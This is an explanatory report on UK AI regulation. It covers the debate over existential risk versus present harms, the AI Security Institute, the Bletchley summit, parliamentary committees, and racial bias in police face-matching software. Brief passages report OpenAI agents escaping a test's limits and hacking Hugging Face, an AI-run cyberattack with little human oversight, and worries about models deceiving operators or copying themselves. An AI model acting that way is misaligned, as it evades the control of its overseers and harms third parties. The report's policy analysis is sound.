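# Existential risk and present harms in UK AI policy: what should regulation address?

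## What are the two kinds of risk, and how does Britain regulate AI?

British politicians, officials, researchers and campaigners have argued since 2023 about the purpose of regulating artificial intelligence (AI). Some want the law to guard against catastrophe, including human extinction, from the most advanced systems. Others want it to deal with inaccurate and biased systems that police forces, employers and public bodies already use. Many want both, but disagree about which should come first and whether one statute could do both. Parliament has passed no general AI law, and Britain relies on existing regulators and a government testing body without legal powers. Breese (2026), in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, described legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and addressing present harm.

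Two events from 2026 show how different the concerns can be. In January, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer living in Southampton, for a £3,000 burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes. Face-matching software had matched an old police photograph of him to CCTV footage of someone else. Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, report that officers held him for nearly ten hours, although by his account the suspect looked about ten years younger and had no beard.

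In November the AI Security Institute (2026), the government's testing body, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about a future danger. AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and the institute believed, while stressing its uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The most extreme form of this worry is a system that nobody can stop. Burnham read the quoted passage to MPs the next day, according to the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

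### What the terms mean

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Extinction is the best-known version, but a future in which people survive but can never again direct the AI systems around them would count too. Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, can also be brief and local, and such an episode can be worrying without threatening humanity's survival. In July 2026, for example, several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah MP pressed the AI minister about the incident in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

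Present harms, also called near-term harms, come from AI systems already in use. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights, gives examples: faked sexual images of women and girls, prisoner profiling that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people, software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and face scanning in public without consent.

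Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the list of models changes every few months. The MPs behind the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) distinguish it from conventional tools, which perform one specific task. The software that picked out Choudhury is a conventional tool in this sense. A German company, Cognitec, is its developer, the firm that builds the system; the police are the deployer, the organisation that puts it to use on customers, staff or citizens. A law written only for frontier models would never touch that software. (The reverse is not quite true, since general-purpose models can also produce faked images and wrong answers.)

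Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. Gregor Schmid, a partner at the law firm Taylor Wessing, told Breese that it "is not a defined legal concept". There is also no agreement on how much computing power it would take to build one. Anyone drafting a ban therefore first has to decide what to measure to determine which systems it covers.

Accuracy is how often a system's outputs are correct, for a stated task and a stated group of people. Bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats or misjudges different groups. The police software shows why both definitions refer to groups. In Home Office-commissioned tests reported by Wilding and Booth, the software at certain settings produced false positives (matches to the wrong person) for 5.5% of black faces, 4.0% of Asian faces and 0.04% of white faces. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000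 searches, 900 on white faces, 50 on Asian faces and 50 on black faces, those rates would give only about five false matches, or half a percent, but more than nine in ten of them would be in the tenth of searches that involved black or Asian people.

A system can also be wrong about one person even when there is no evidence of bias. In February 2024 live facial recognition, which scans passers-by against a police watchlist, matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother. He and a campaigner later challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy on the technology and lost. The deciding issue in the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) was whether the policy left officers too much discretion. The judges said the merits of the technology were not their concern.

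Blame is harder to assign in these cases because people decide how to act on the software's output. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology office, when police search for a suspect after a crime, the software lists the most similar faces, an operator verifies a match, and investigating officers decide what to do with it. Thames Valley Police conceded to Choudhury that bias in the software may have led to his arrest, but maintained that the arrest was lawful and based on an officer's own visual assessment. If both claims are right, the human check failed to catch the software's error, and better software alone would not fully solve the problem.

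### Why misuse falls between the camps

Misuse means deliberately using a working AI system to cause harm. In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government's February 2024 response to a consultation, the technology secretary sorted concerns about AI into societal harms, misuse risks and autonomy risks. Societal harms correspond roughly to the present-harms agenda, and autonomy risks to loss of control.

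Cyberattacks and biological weapons are the two standard examples, and neither fits neatly as a present harm or an existential risk. A criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's network hurts identifiable people now, and nobody has lost control of the system, because it is doing what its user asked. But the danger grows with the model's capability, so it depends partly on what frontier developers build. One obvious remedy, testing models before release and withholding what is dangerous, also addresses the concerns of people worried about extinction. With biological weapons, the harm is mostly prospective and the possible scale much larger. A person can dismiss the idea of machines rebelling and still fear a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

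The evidence of misuse is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Part of the increase in reports could come from victims looking harder for signs of AI, but that alone would not easily explain such a large jump. On biological weapons, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites the head of MI5, the domestic security service, on rogue actors' interest in using AI, which is weaker evidence than an attack.

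Ministers can also regulate frontier AI to prevent misuse, without taking a position on extinction. In October 2026 the government tabled a new clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) says the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The bill had not become law by the end of November.

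### Two meanings of "standards"

People in this debate use "standards" to mean different things. Public standards are the conduct the country expects of public bodies under the Seven Principles of Public Life: selflessness, integrity, objectivity, accountability, openness, honesty and leadership. The principles date from 1995 and bind ministers, civil servants, police officers, council staff and others who hold public office, mainly through codes of conduct. They also extend to contractors who deliver public services. An official who relies on an AI system must still decide on the merits (objectivity), answer for the decision (accountability) and be open about how they made it (openness). All of this is harder when nobody in the office understands how the system works.

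Technical standards are agreed specifications for building, testing or auditing a product. They are usually voluntary until a law or contract requires them. Engineers and officials write them in bodies such as ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international committee for AI standards. The AI Security Institute contributes to this committee, according to the OECD. One proposal about technical standards, made by Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, is for the UK Accreditation Service to certify the firms that evaluate AI models. Another is the Prime Minister's Office's promise, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), that the institute will publish details of new international standards for the G20 countries to discuss.

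A product can meet one kind of standard while its user breaches the other. For example, a police force could buy face-matching software that passes every agreed test, then arrest people based on a match alone and give them no explanation afterwards.

### Five principles and no statute

Britain's approach to regulating AI dates from a white paper of March 2023. A white paper is a statement of government policy and has no legal force of its own. In this one, ministers set five principles for the use of AI across the economy. Applied to police face matching, they come to something like this:

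- Safety, security and robustness: the software works reliably in real conditions, and outsiders cannot tamper with it.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people can find out that the police use it, and officers know what a match score means.
- Fairness: it does not discriminate unlawfully between groups.
- Accountability and governance: a named person answers for its use.
- Contestability and redress: somebody in Choudhury's position can challenge the match and obtain a remedy.

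In the UK government's *UK unveils world leading approach to innovation*, the announcement that accompanied the white paper, ministers rejected a single AI regulator and gave the work to existing ones, such as the Health and Safety Executive, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Competition and Markets Authority. Under this sector-led approach, each regulator uses its existing powers to deal with AI in its own field. Ministers reasoned that a regulator who knows hospitals or workplaces would judge an AI tool there better than a generalist could, and that "heavy-handed legislation" might stifle innovation.

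The principles are also voluntary, and each regulator decides how to consider them, according to the UK government's *Implementing the UK’s AI regulatory principles* (2024). A regulator can still enforce the law it already administers, including equality and data protection law, but it cannot fine anyone for breaching a principle.

In practice the arrangement spreads responsibility widely. After the tests of the police software, the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter with support from the Forensic Science Regulator, according to the UK government's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*. Neither body is an AI regulator. They may be the right choice for a problem that is partly about policing, but this approach depends on somebody noticing the problem and deciding who should handle it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found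 in 2026 that no single body co-ordinates AI regulation and called the legal landscape "patchy and confused". Ministers had also complained of a confusing patchwork in 2023, but they were worried about the burden on business.

Limited funding also constrains regulators. In *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee judged the £10 million then on offer to help regulators cope with AI "clearly insufficient", even compared with the leading developers' revenues in the UK alone.

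This arrangement is weakest for frontier models. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, describes British regulators as governing AI "at point of use", which means they can do little until somebody deploys a system in a regulated field. That is late but workable for a biased recruitment tool. However, a model that is dangerous in itself, perhaps while still inside the company that built it, may have no regulated use at all. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that outside sector rules and general emergency powers there is "nothing framed specifically at frontier models". Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised to fill that gap, but it has not yet passed a law that does.

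### The AI Security Institute

The government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. It is part of the Cabinet Office. By its own account, it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and tests leading models before and after release. Its tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, models' ability to act on their own, the strength of their safeguards and their effects on society. It also publishes its testing software and advises ministers. It cannot make a company hand over a model, delay a release or report an accident. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have voluntarily let it test their models. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews.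 Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access resumed after 17 days, but that no British law could have restored it.

Sector regulators have legal powers, but few of these apply to frontier developers, while AISI has expertise and access but no legal powers. People in either camp can therefore conclude that the government has neglected the risks they worry about.

### What committees and bills can do

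Much of the argument happens in Parliament, through three instruments of very different strength.

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs, peers or both that examines an area of policy. It can call for documents, question witnesses and publish reports, and the government normally replies to a report within about two months. It cannot change the law or oblige ministers to accept its advice, so its power lies in getting people to answer in public. On 13 October 2026 the business committee heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain why they had left over safety, then immediately put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Committees do sometimes change policy. In 2023 the science committee recommended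 that the government check whether regulators had gaps in their powers, and the government agreed. Influence is harder to establish when a minister merely reaches the same position as a committee. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham that the Prime Minister's four principles for AI safety echoed the committee's report, but Burnham credited AISI and conversations with the companies and other leaders.

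A government bill is the instrument that can create a regulator, impose duties on developers or make something a crime. Ministers introduce it, both Houses debate and amend it, and it becomes law on royal assent. The government controls most of the Commons timetable and usually has a majority, so most of its bills pass. Other members can propose clauses of their own if these fall within the bill's subject, so a bill on cyber security attracts amendments about AI. In the Commons, ministers can usually defeat amendments they dislike, but a defeat in the Lords may push them to compromise.

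A backbencher's bill, formally a private member's bill, comes from an MP or peer who is not a minister. In principle it can do nearly everything a government bill can, but it needs ministers' co-operation to spend significant public money. It usually fails for lack of time. The Commons sets aside only 13 Fridays a session for such bills, a ballot gives priority to 20 MPs, and a few opponents can keep speaking until the time for a bill runs out. A bill that starts in the Lords also needs an MP to take it up, and then waits behind the bills already in the Commons. Very few become law unless the government supports them or at least chooses not to block them. Members still introduce them because a bill gives Parliament a worked-out text to consider and, if it is debated, a minister has to say what is wrong with it.

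## How did extinction risk enter British AI policy, and who objected?

The government's white paper of March 2023 presented AI mainly as a technology to encourage, with risks that existing regulators could handle. Seven months later, at the Royal Society, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted a warning about human extinction. The change happened without new legislation, through decisions about money, names and advisers, most of which attracted little notice at the time.

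### A taskforce changes purpose

In April 2023 ministers gave £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks. According to the timeline in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), ministers wanted the taskforce to speed up Britain's own AI capability and encourage people to adopt safe models, aims that had little to do with extinction.

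The mood changed in May, when Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Downing Street afterwards listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. Days later, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. In June, Sunak announced a global summit on AI safety, and Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, took over the taskforce. By September it had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce and had advisers from AI research and national security.

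Ministers also closed two older advisory bodies that summer: the AI Council, which had promoted AI skills and adoption, and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, told the Lords committee that the government wanted more agility and had not lost interest in responsible innovation. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, thought the government had "pivoted" to a narrow focus on safety and security risks. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, replied that only the public rhetoric had changed. She was partly right, since the technology department was still funding research on fairness and schemes to help businesses adopt AI. But by November the taskforce's original work on British capability and public-sector AI had gone back to the department, and the taskforce itself was about to become a safety institute.

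### Sunak's case for worrying without legislating

Sunak (2023) made the fullest argument for the new priority in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, on 26 October. He began with weapons, terrorism and fraud, and ended with loss of control, as the most unlikely and most extreme case. He then quoted the May statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". He told listeners not to lose sleep over the risk, and said some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that an unlikely outcome still deserves action if it would be bad enough, particularly when the people building the technology are among those warning of it.

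Officials had been similarly guarded in a UK government paper published the day before. They found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI, but noted that many experts considered this highly unlikely. For such a threat to arise, AI systems would have to outpace people's countermeasures, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off.

Sunak proposed a modest remedy, a government testing body called the AI Safety Institute. Only the developers were testing their models, he said, and the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". The government would not rush to regulate, he said, because it had a presumption in favour of innovation and because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. Sunak therefore treated uncertainty as a reason both to take the risk of extinction seriously and to delay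 legislation. These positions are compatible if testing comes first and law follows, but he did not say how the government would know when it had learned enough to legislate.

### Objections before the summit

Critics had objected well before the speech. In September, Davies and Birtwistle (2023) warned in *Seizing the 'AI moment'* that a narrow definition of safety would exclude existing systems and turn attention to speculative challenges. Both worked at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society. Tech Monitor reported that Birtwistle also objected to the government narrowing the summit to frontier AI, despite considerable evidence of harm from current systems, including discrimination in recruitment and public services.

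The largest protest came on 30 October, two days before the summit, when more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners signed an open letter to Sunak. They included the Trades Union Congress (TUC), Amnesty International, Liberty and Mozilla. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reproduces long extracts. The signatories objected to the summit's focus on "speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier systems. They also objected to the guest list, which included the companies that built those systems but left out most of the people affected by AI. Their examples of present harm were workers fired by an algorithm, borrowers profiled by postcode and discredited predictive policing. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, one of the organisers, added that British public bodies were already exposing citizens to error and bias on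 a massive scale.

The signatories did not deny that future risks existed, but argued that addressing current harms would lay the foundations for managing them. This is plausible for some measures, such as independent testing, but much less so for others, such as a right to challenge an automated dismissal, which would do nothing about a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

Other critics worried more about market power. At a Royal Society event reported in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which makes generative AI models, said talk of frontier risk left out "more everyday risks" and the possible collapse of competition. Gina Neff, who ran a technology and democracy centre at Cambridge, said the summit would not discuss who would benefit from AI's new monopolies.

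### LeCun, Hassabis and regulatory capture

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the harshest version of the competition argument. The weekend before the summit, he accused Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" to achieve regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself. He expected fear of AI to produce rules that would eliminate open models and leave a few companies in control, an outcome he called a catastrophe in its own right.

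In NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*, Hassabis denied seeking regulatory capture. He said policy had to address near-term harms such as bias, as well as misuse and the longer-term problem of keeping very capable systems controllable. He wanted the discussion to start early, not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

Both men had commercial interests at stake. Meta was one of the largest companies releasing open models, and Google DeepMind was advising the British government before the summit. They argued mostly about motives, which mattered less than either side supposed. Whether a warning is sincere or self-interested doesn't determine if it is true, or if it will lead to rules that only rich companies can afford to follow.

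The dispute continued after the summit. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body. Developers would submit models to it for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. That month, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the familiar fear of regulatory capture, since the largest companies already have the lawyers and security teams for a complex certification process and start-ups do not.

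### Bletchley Park

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). It covered more than the critics had expected, listing fairness, bias, privacy and accountability among issues it called critically important before turning to frontier AI. It then warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, but did not use the words "extinction" or "existential".

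Jack Stilgoe, a University College London professor who had criticised the focus on existential risk, was "pleasantly surprised" by the range of risks, according to The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*. But the agenda for future work was narrower. Governments agreed to study frontier risks together and develop policies on them, but made no comparable plan for bias in housing, employment or policing.

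Some of the objectors attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Amba Kak, who ran the AI Now Institute, an American research group, asked in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* what would happen to systems already on the market with known effects on jobs and privacy. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023), participants in one roundtable called the societal risks of known frontier AI "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". That is a serious charge, but it does not concern extinction, which shows how loosely people were using the word "existential". In CDT's *Civil Society Communique* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute and other groups said that only a small subset of civil society had been invited, so the views of those invited could not stand for those of all the communities affected.

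One of the organisers' answers, given by Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, was that nobody had yet done in-depth international work solely on frontier AI. Marsh disagreed in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. He pointed to many well-funded organisations, often with ties to technology companies, that already worked on catastrophic risk, and thought governments should act as a counterweight to them.

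Matt Clifford, who helped organise the summit for Sunak, told reporters that it was "focused on next year's models" and called critics' distinction between short-term and long-term risk overblown, according to Bloomberg's *AI doomers take center stage at the UK's AI Summit*. He later told a House of Commons committee that unacceptable bias was itself a safety risk. These were good answers to the charge that the summit was about science fiction, but they did not explain why the guest list leaned towards developers. On participation, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit summary of pre-summit engagement* says that outside views helped shape the discussions, and ministers later told UK Parliament that they had gathered feedback from hundreds of British stakeholders. The open letter's signatories, however, had asked for an equal seat at the table, not just consultation.

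By the end of the first day, some participants thought the dispute was easing. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who had called for a pause in developing powerful AI, told Bloomberg that people worried about extinction were realising they needed those warning about immediate harms as allies. On the second day, ten governments, the EU and a group of leading developers backed joint work on safety testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China did not join them, but Meta did, despite LeCun's objections.

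### An institute for bias and loss of control

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and Hogarth remained its chair. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out its mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances. The institute's four evaluation priorities resembled the tests it runs today, but they expressly included biased outputs and systemic discrimination. They also included the risk of losing control, for example if a model could deceive its operators or copy itself.

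The institute was to study only the most advanced AI, which limited this apparent compromise between the camps. Its remit covered a chatbot that gave biased advice, but probably not a simple program that sorted benefit claims. Ministers also said that the institute would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one.

### What the Lords concluded in 2024

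In February 2024 the critics gained support from Parliament. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had spent months examining large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and how they might develop over the next three years. It compared dangers using the scale in the government's National Risk Register, on which a "moderate" event kills 41 to 200 people or costs hundreds of millions of pounds, and a "catastrophic" one kills more than 1,000 or costs tens of billions.

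The committee expected the most immediate security problems to be cyberattacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse images and disinformation. It rated their likely impact as minor to moderate, because models were making existing crimes easier and cheaper but not yet creating new kinds. It thought a catastrophe was unlikely within three years but did not rule one out. It took three routes to catastrophe most seriously: the release of a biological or chemical agent, destructive cyber tools, and the failure of infrastructure that relied on a model. McLean told the committee that scientists had well-understood warning signs for pandemics but none for an AI catastrophe, a gap the committee called an "intelligence blind spot".

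The peers were blunter about existential risk, which they thought almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within ten. They called wider concern about it exaggerated and warned ministers not to let it distract them. They reasoned that no existing system could pose such a threat and that experts disagreed about whether any ever would. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, told them that current models could not make and carry out long-term plans, which they would seemingly need to do to overcome human resistance. But he could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to give them this ability. His evidence supports the committee's three-year forecast much better than its ten-year one.

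The peers and Sunak agreed that extinction was improbable. Sunak thought the potential harm was large enough to justify acting anyway, while the peers ranked risks mainly by how likely each was to occur soon. Yet the peers wanted tougher rules for frontier developers than he did. They recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models because catastrophic misuse could emerge suddenly, and they called it naïve to rely on a few companies' voluntary commitments.

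The committee judged that government attention was "shifting too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". It wanted more work on immediate risks, ethicists and social scientists advising the institute, safeguards against regulatory capture, and more help for British AI companies. ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’* reported that its chair, Baroness Stowell, feared the country would miss an "AI goldrush" through caution about improbable dangers. The unions and rights groups behind the open letter were also impatient with talk of apocalypse, but they had not asked for a commercial boom in AI.

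Later events have cast doubt on some of these forecasts. The committee cited research suggesting that AI agents capable of advanced, largely independent cyberattacks did not yet exist, and a government assessment that generative AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a large cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight. LeCun again alleged regulatory capture, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, which makes Russell's remark about planning look dated too, although such an intrusion is still far from a long-term plan to overcome human resistance. Peers had hoped that concern about existential risk would decline as understanding grew, but the AI Security Institute's letter to Andy Burnham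 in November 2026 suggests that concern has increased.

Other forecasts have held up so far. The three-year forecast on catastrophe runs until early 2027, and Britain has not yet had an AI disaster on that scale. The general election of July 2024 did not lead to a lasting dispute over the result, which was the committee's worst case for disinformation. The ten-year forecast on existential risk cannot be judged before 2034.

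### The Commons report of May 2024

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported on AI governance at the end of May 2024, just after Sunak had called that election. It set out twelve challenges, from bias to existential risk, but its MPs were less interested than the peers in ranking them. They emphasised the "black box" problem, that people often cannot trace how a model reached its answer. Because this means bias may not be visible in a model's design, the MPs wanted more testing of what models produce.

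They were also worried by reports that some developers had not let the AI Safety Institute test models before release, and asked the next government to name any developers that refused. They said ministers should be ready to legislate if existing regulators and voluntary promises proved insufficient. Access to models matters to both camps because outsiders need it to test for discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities.

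### Bias leaves the remit

After Labour won the 2024 election, its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Bias had been one of its four evaluation priorities in 2023, but free speech had not. The institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and it gained a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office.

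Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee. The new name reflected serious risks with security implications, he wrote, and matched what the public expected of such a body. The model capabilities most relevant to national security had also risen clearly over the previous 18 months. Loss of control stayed in view, because Kyle warned that future risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. (In Munich, where he announced the change, Kyle, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, had rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists".)

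He also maintained that the institute's work would not change, and said in a written statement on the AI Security Institute that its staff had always focused on security. That may be a fair account of how they spent their time, but it does not fit the founding paper, in which ministers had promised to evaluate biased outputs and discrimination.

Critics objected to the rebrand for different reasons. Bhatti, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* that the institute should have been promoting the use of AI. Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, feared superficial checks on military AI in the name of security. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the change as part of a turn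 away from safety and towards American priorities, because Britain had joined the United States that same week in refusing to sign an international AI statement in Paris. The government said the Paris text lacked practical clarity and avoided harder questions about security. "Away from safety" fits the institute's decision to drop bias better than it fits its work on weapons and loss of control, which continued.

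The sharpest protest was over dropping bias from the institute's remit. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". Birtwistle said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms it had removed. Kyle replied that his department was handling bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that systems are trustworthy. The Lords committee had put the challenge's budget at £400,000, while the institute had £100 million for its first two financial years.

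## What harm do inaccurate and biased systems do in Britain now?

In December 2025, less than ten months after ministers dropped bias from the AI Security Institute's remit, the Home Office published evidence of bias in face-matching software that police across Britain were using. The results, which came out a month before officers arrested Alvi Choudhury, show in unusual detail how such a system can be excellent at one task and unfair at another.

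### Police face matching

To identify an unknown suspect, police compare a CCTV still or other picture with the more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Police can set a threshold, the minimum similarity score a stored face needs to appear on the list of matches.

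For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), scientists at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, used software to search about 180,000 real custody photographs for 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets). The collection had equal numbers of white, Asian and black people, and of men and women. When a volunteer's own photograph was in the collection and no threshold was set, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. It never mistook one of a pair of identical twins for the other.

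Another 3,914 searches were for volunteers whose photographs were not in the collection, so the correct result was an empty list. In these searches, at a threshold of 0.80, white people had a lower rate of false matches than the other two groups. The higher rate for black people was almost entirely among women, at 9.9% compared with 0.4% for black men. People under 42 also had higher rates than older people.

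The 0.04% rate for white people may reflect a single false match, and its standard error (a measure of how far chance could have moved it) is as large as the rate itself. The ratio between the rates for black and white people, well over 100 to one, is therefore unreliable, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between them.

### What a stricter threshold gains and loses

If police ran 10,000 searches per group for people who had no photograph in the database, the laboratory's rates at a threshold of 0.80 would give 4 false matches for white people, 400 for Asian people and 550 for black people. The table adds two stricter thresholds. Because stricter thresholds miss more correct matches, it also shows how many the software would miss in another 10,000 searches per group for people who do have a photograph in the database.

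| Group searched for | False matches at 0.80 | at 0.85 | at 0.90 | Missed matches at 0.80 | at 0.85 | at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4 | 0 | 0 | 130 | 310 | 870 |
| Asian | 400 | 20 | 0 | 60 | 80 | 210 |
| Black | 550 | 60 | 0 | 80 | 320 | 1,310 |
| Black women only | 990 | 120 | 0 | 60 | 200 | 990 |
| Black men only | 40 | 0 | 0 | 110 | 470 | 1,700 |

Raising the match threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would cut false matches across the three ethnic groups from 954 to 80, but increase missed matches from 270 to 710. That is worthwhile for anyone who thinks pointing police at an innocent person is worse than losing a lead. The case is weaker if most of the people police look for are in the database, because missed matches would then be more common than in these figures, which assume an even split between people who are in it and people who aren't. Raising the threshold to 0.90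 is harder to defend, since it would remove the last 80 false matches but add 1,680 missed ones. At that setting, the software would fail to find black men most often, which is bad for the victims of any crimes those men had committed.

Police forces knew about this kind of trade-off. Wilding and Boffey report that forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The complaint had some merit, because a stricter system does miss real leads. But a longer list of suspects helps only if the extra names are likely to include the right person.

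These are counts of searches that showed an investigator at least one wrong person, and most such searches presumably do not end in an arrest. The laboratory did not test how well officers reject wrong matches. Its tests were also easier than real searches, because the photographs were mostly of good quality, unlike much CCTV, and the police database is about a hundred times larger than the test collection. A larger database is more likely to contain a lookalike, so the real false match rates at a given threshold are probably higher, though nobody can tell from these tests by how much.

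### Who gets the false match

A false match implicates someone with a custody photograph, as it did Choudhury, rather than the person in the CCTV still. To estimate who would be wrongly matched, the laboratory reweighted its searches to reflect the ethnicity and sex of people police had arrested, using a loose threshold of 0.70. Black and Asian people made up about 18% of those arrested but 56% of the people wrongly placed at the top of the search results. Black women made up 1% of those arrested and 9% of those wrongly placed at the top.

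The same exercise shows that whom the police search for can matter more than the software's bias, which is another reason why better software would not be a complete remedy. When the number of searches was equal for each group, black women's share of the wrong people rose to 37%, and white men's fell from 29% to 4%.

The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, had not known about any of this. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called it "disappointing that we had not previously been told", given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police. The software was also an old version, which Cognitec released in 2020 and has since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec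 software*.

The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a press report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. This is encouraging but weaker than it sounds, because the old software would have passed the same test at a threshold of 0.85. At that threshold, the laboratory found no statistically significant differences in false match rates, although it measured rates of 1.2% for black women and zero for white people. A test on 401 volunteers can miss a difference that would matter over many thousands of searches.

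The same press report describes plans to extend searches to passport and immigration records. The searches could then wrongly match almost anyone with a passport, not only people whom police have photographed in custody.

### The Universal Credit fraud model

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to score requests for Universal Credit advances by their risk of fraud, even when it has no prior reason to suspect the claimant. Universal Credit is the main working-age benefit, and an advance is a repayable sum that new claimants can request to live on until their first payment arrives. The DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. The model sends the riskiest requests to an official, who approves or refuses them.

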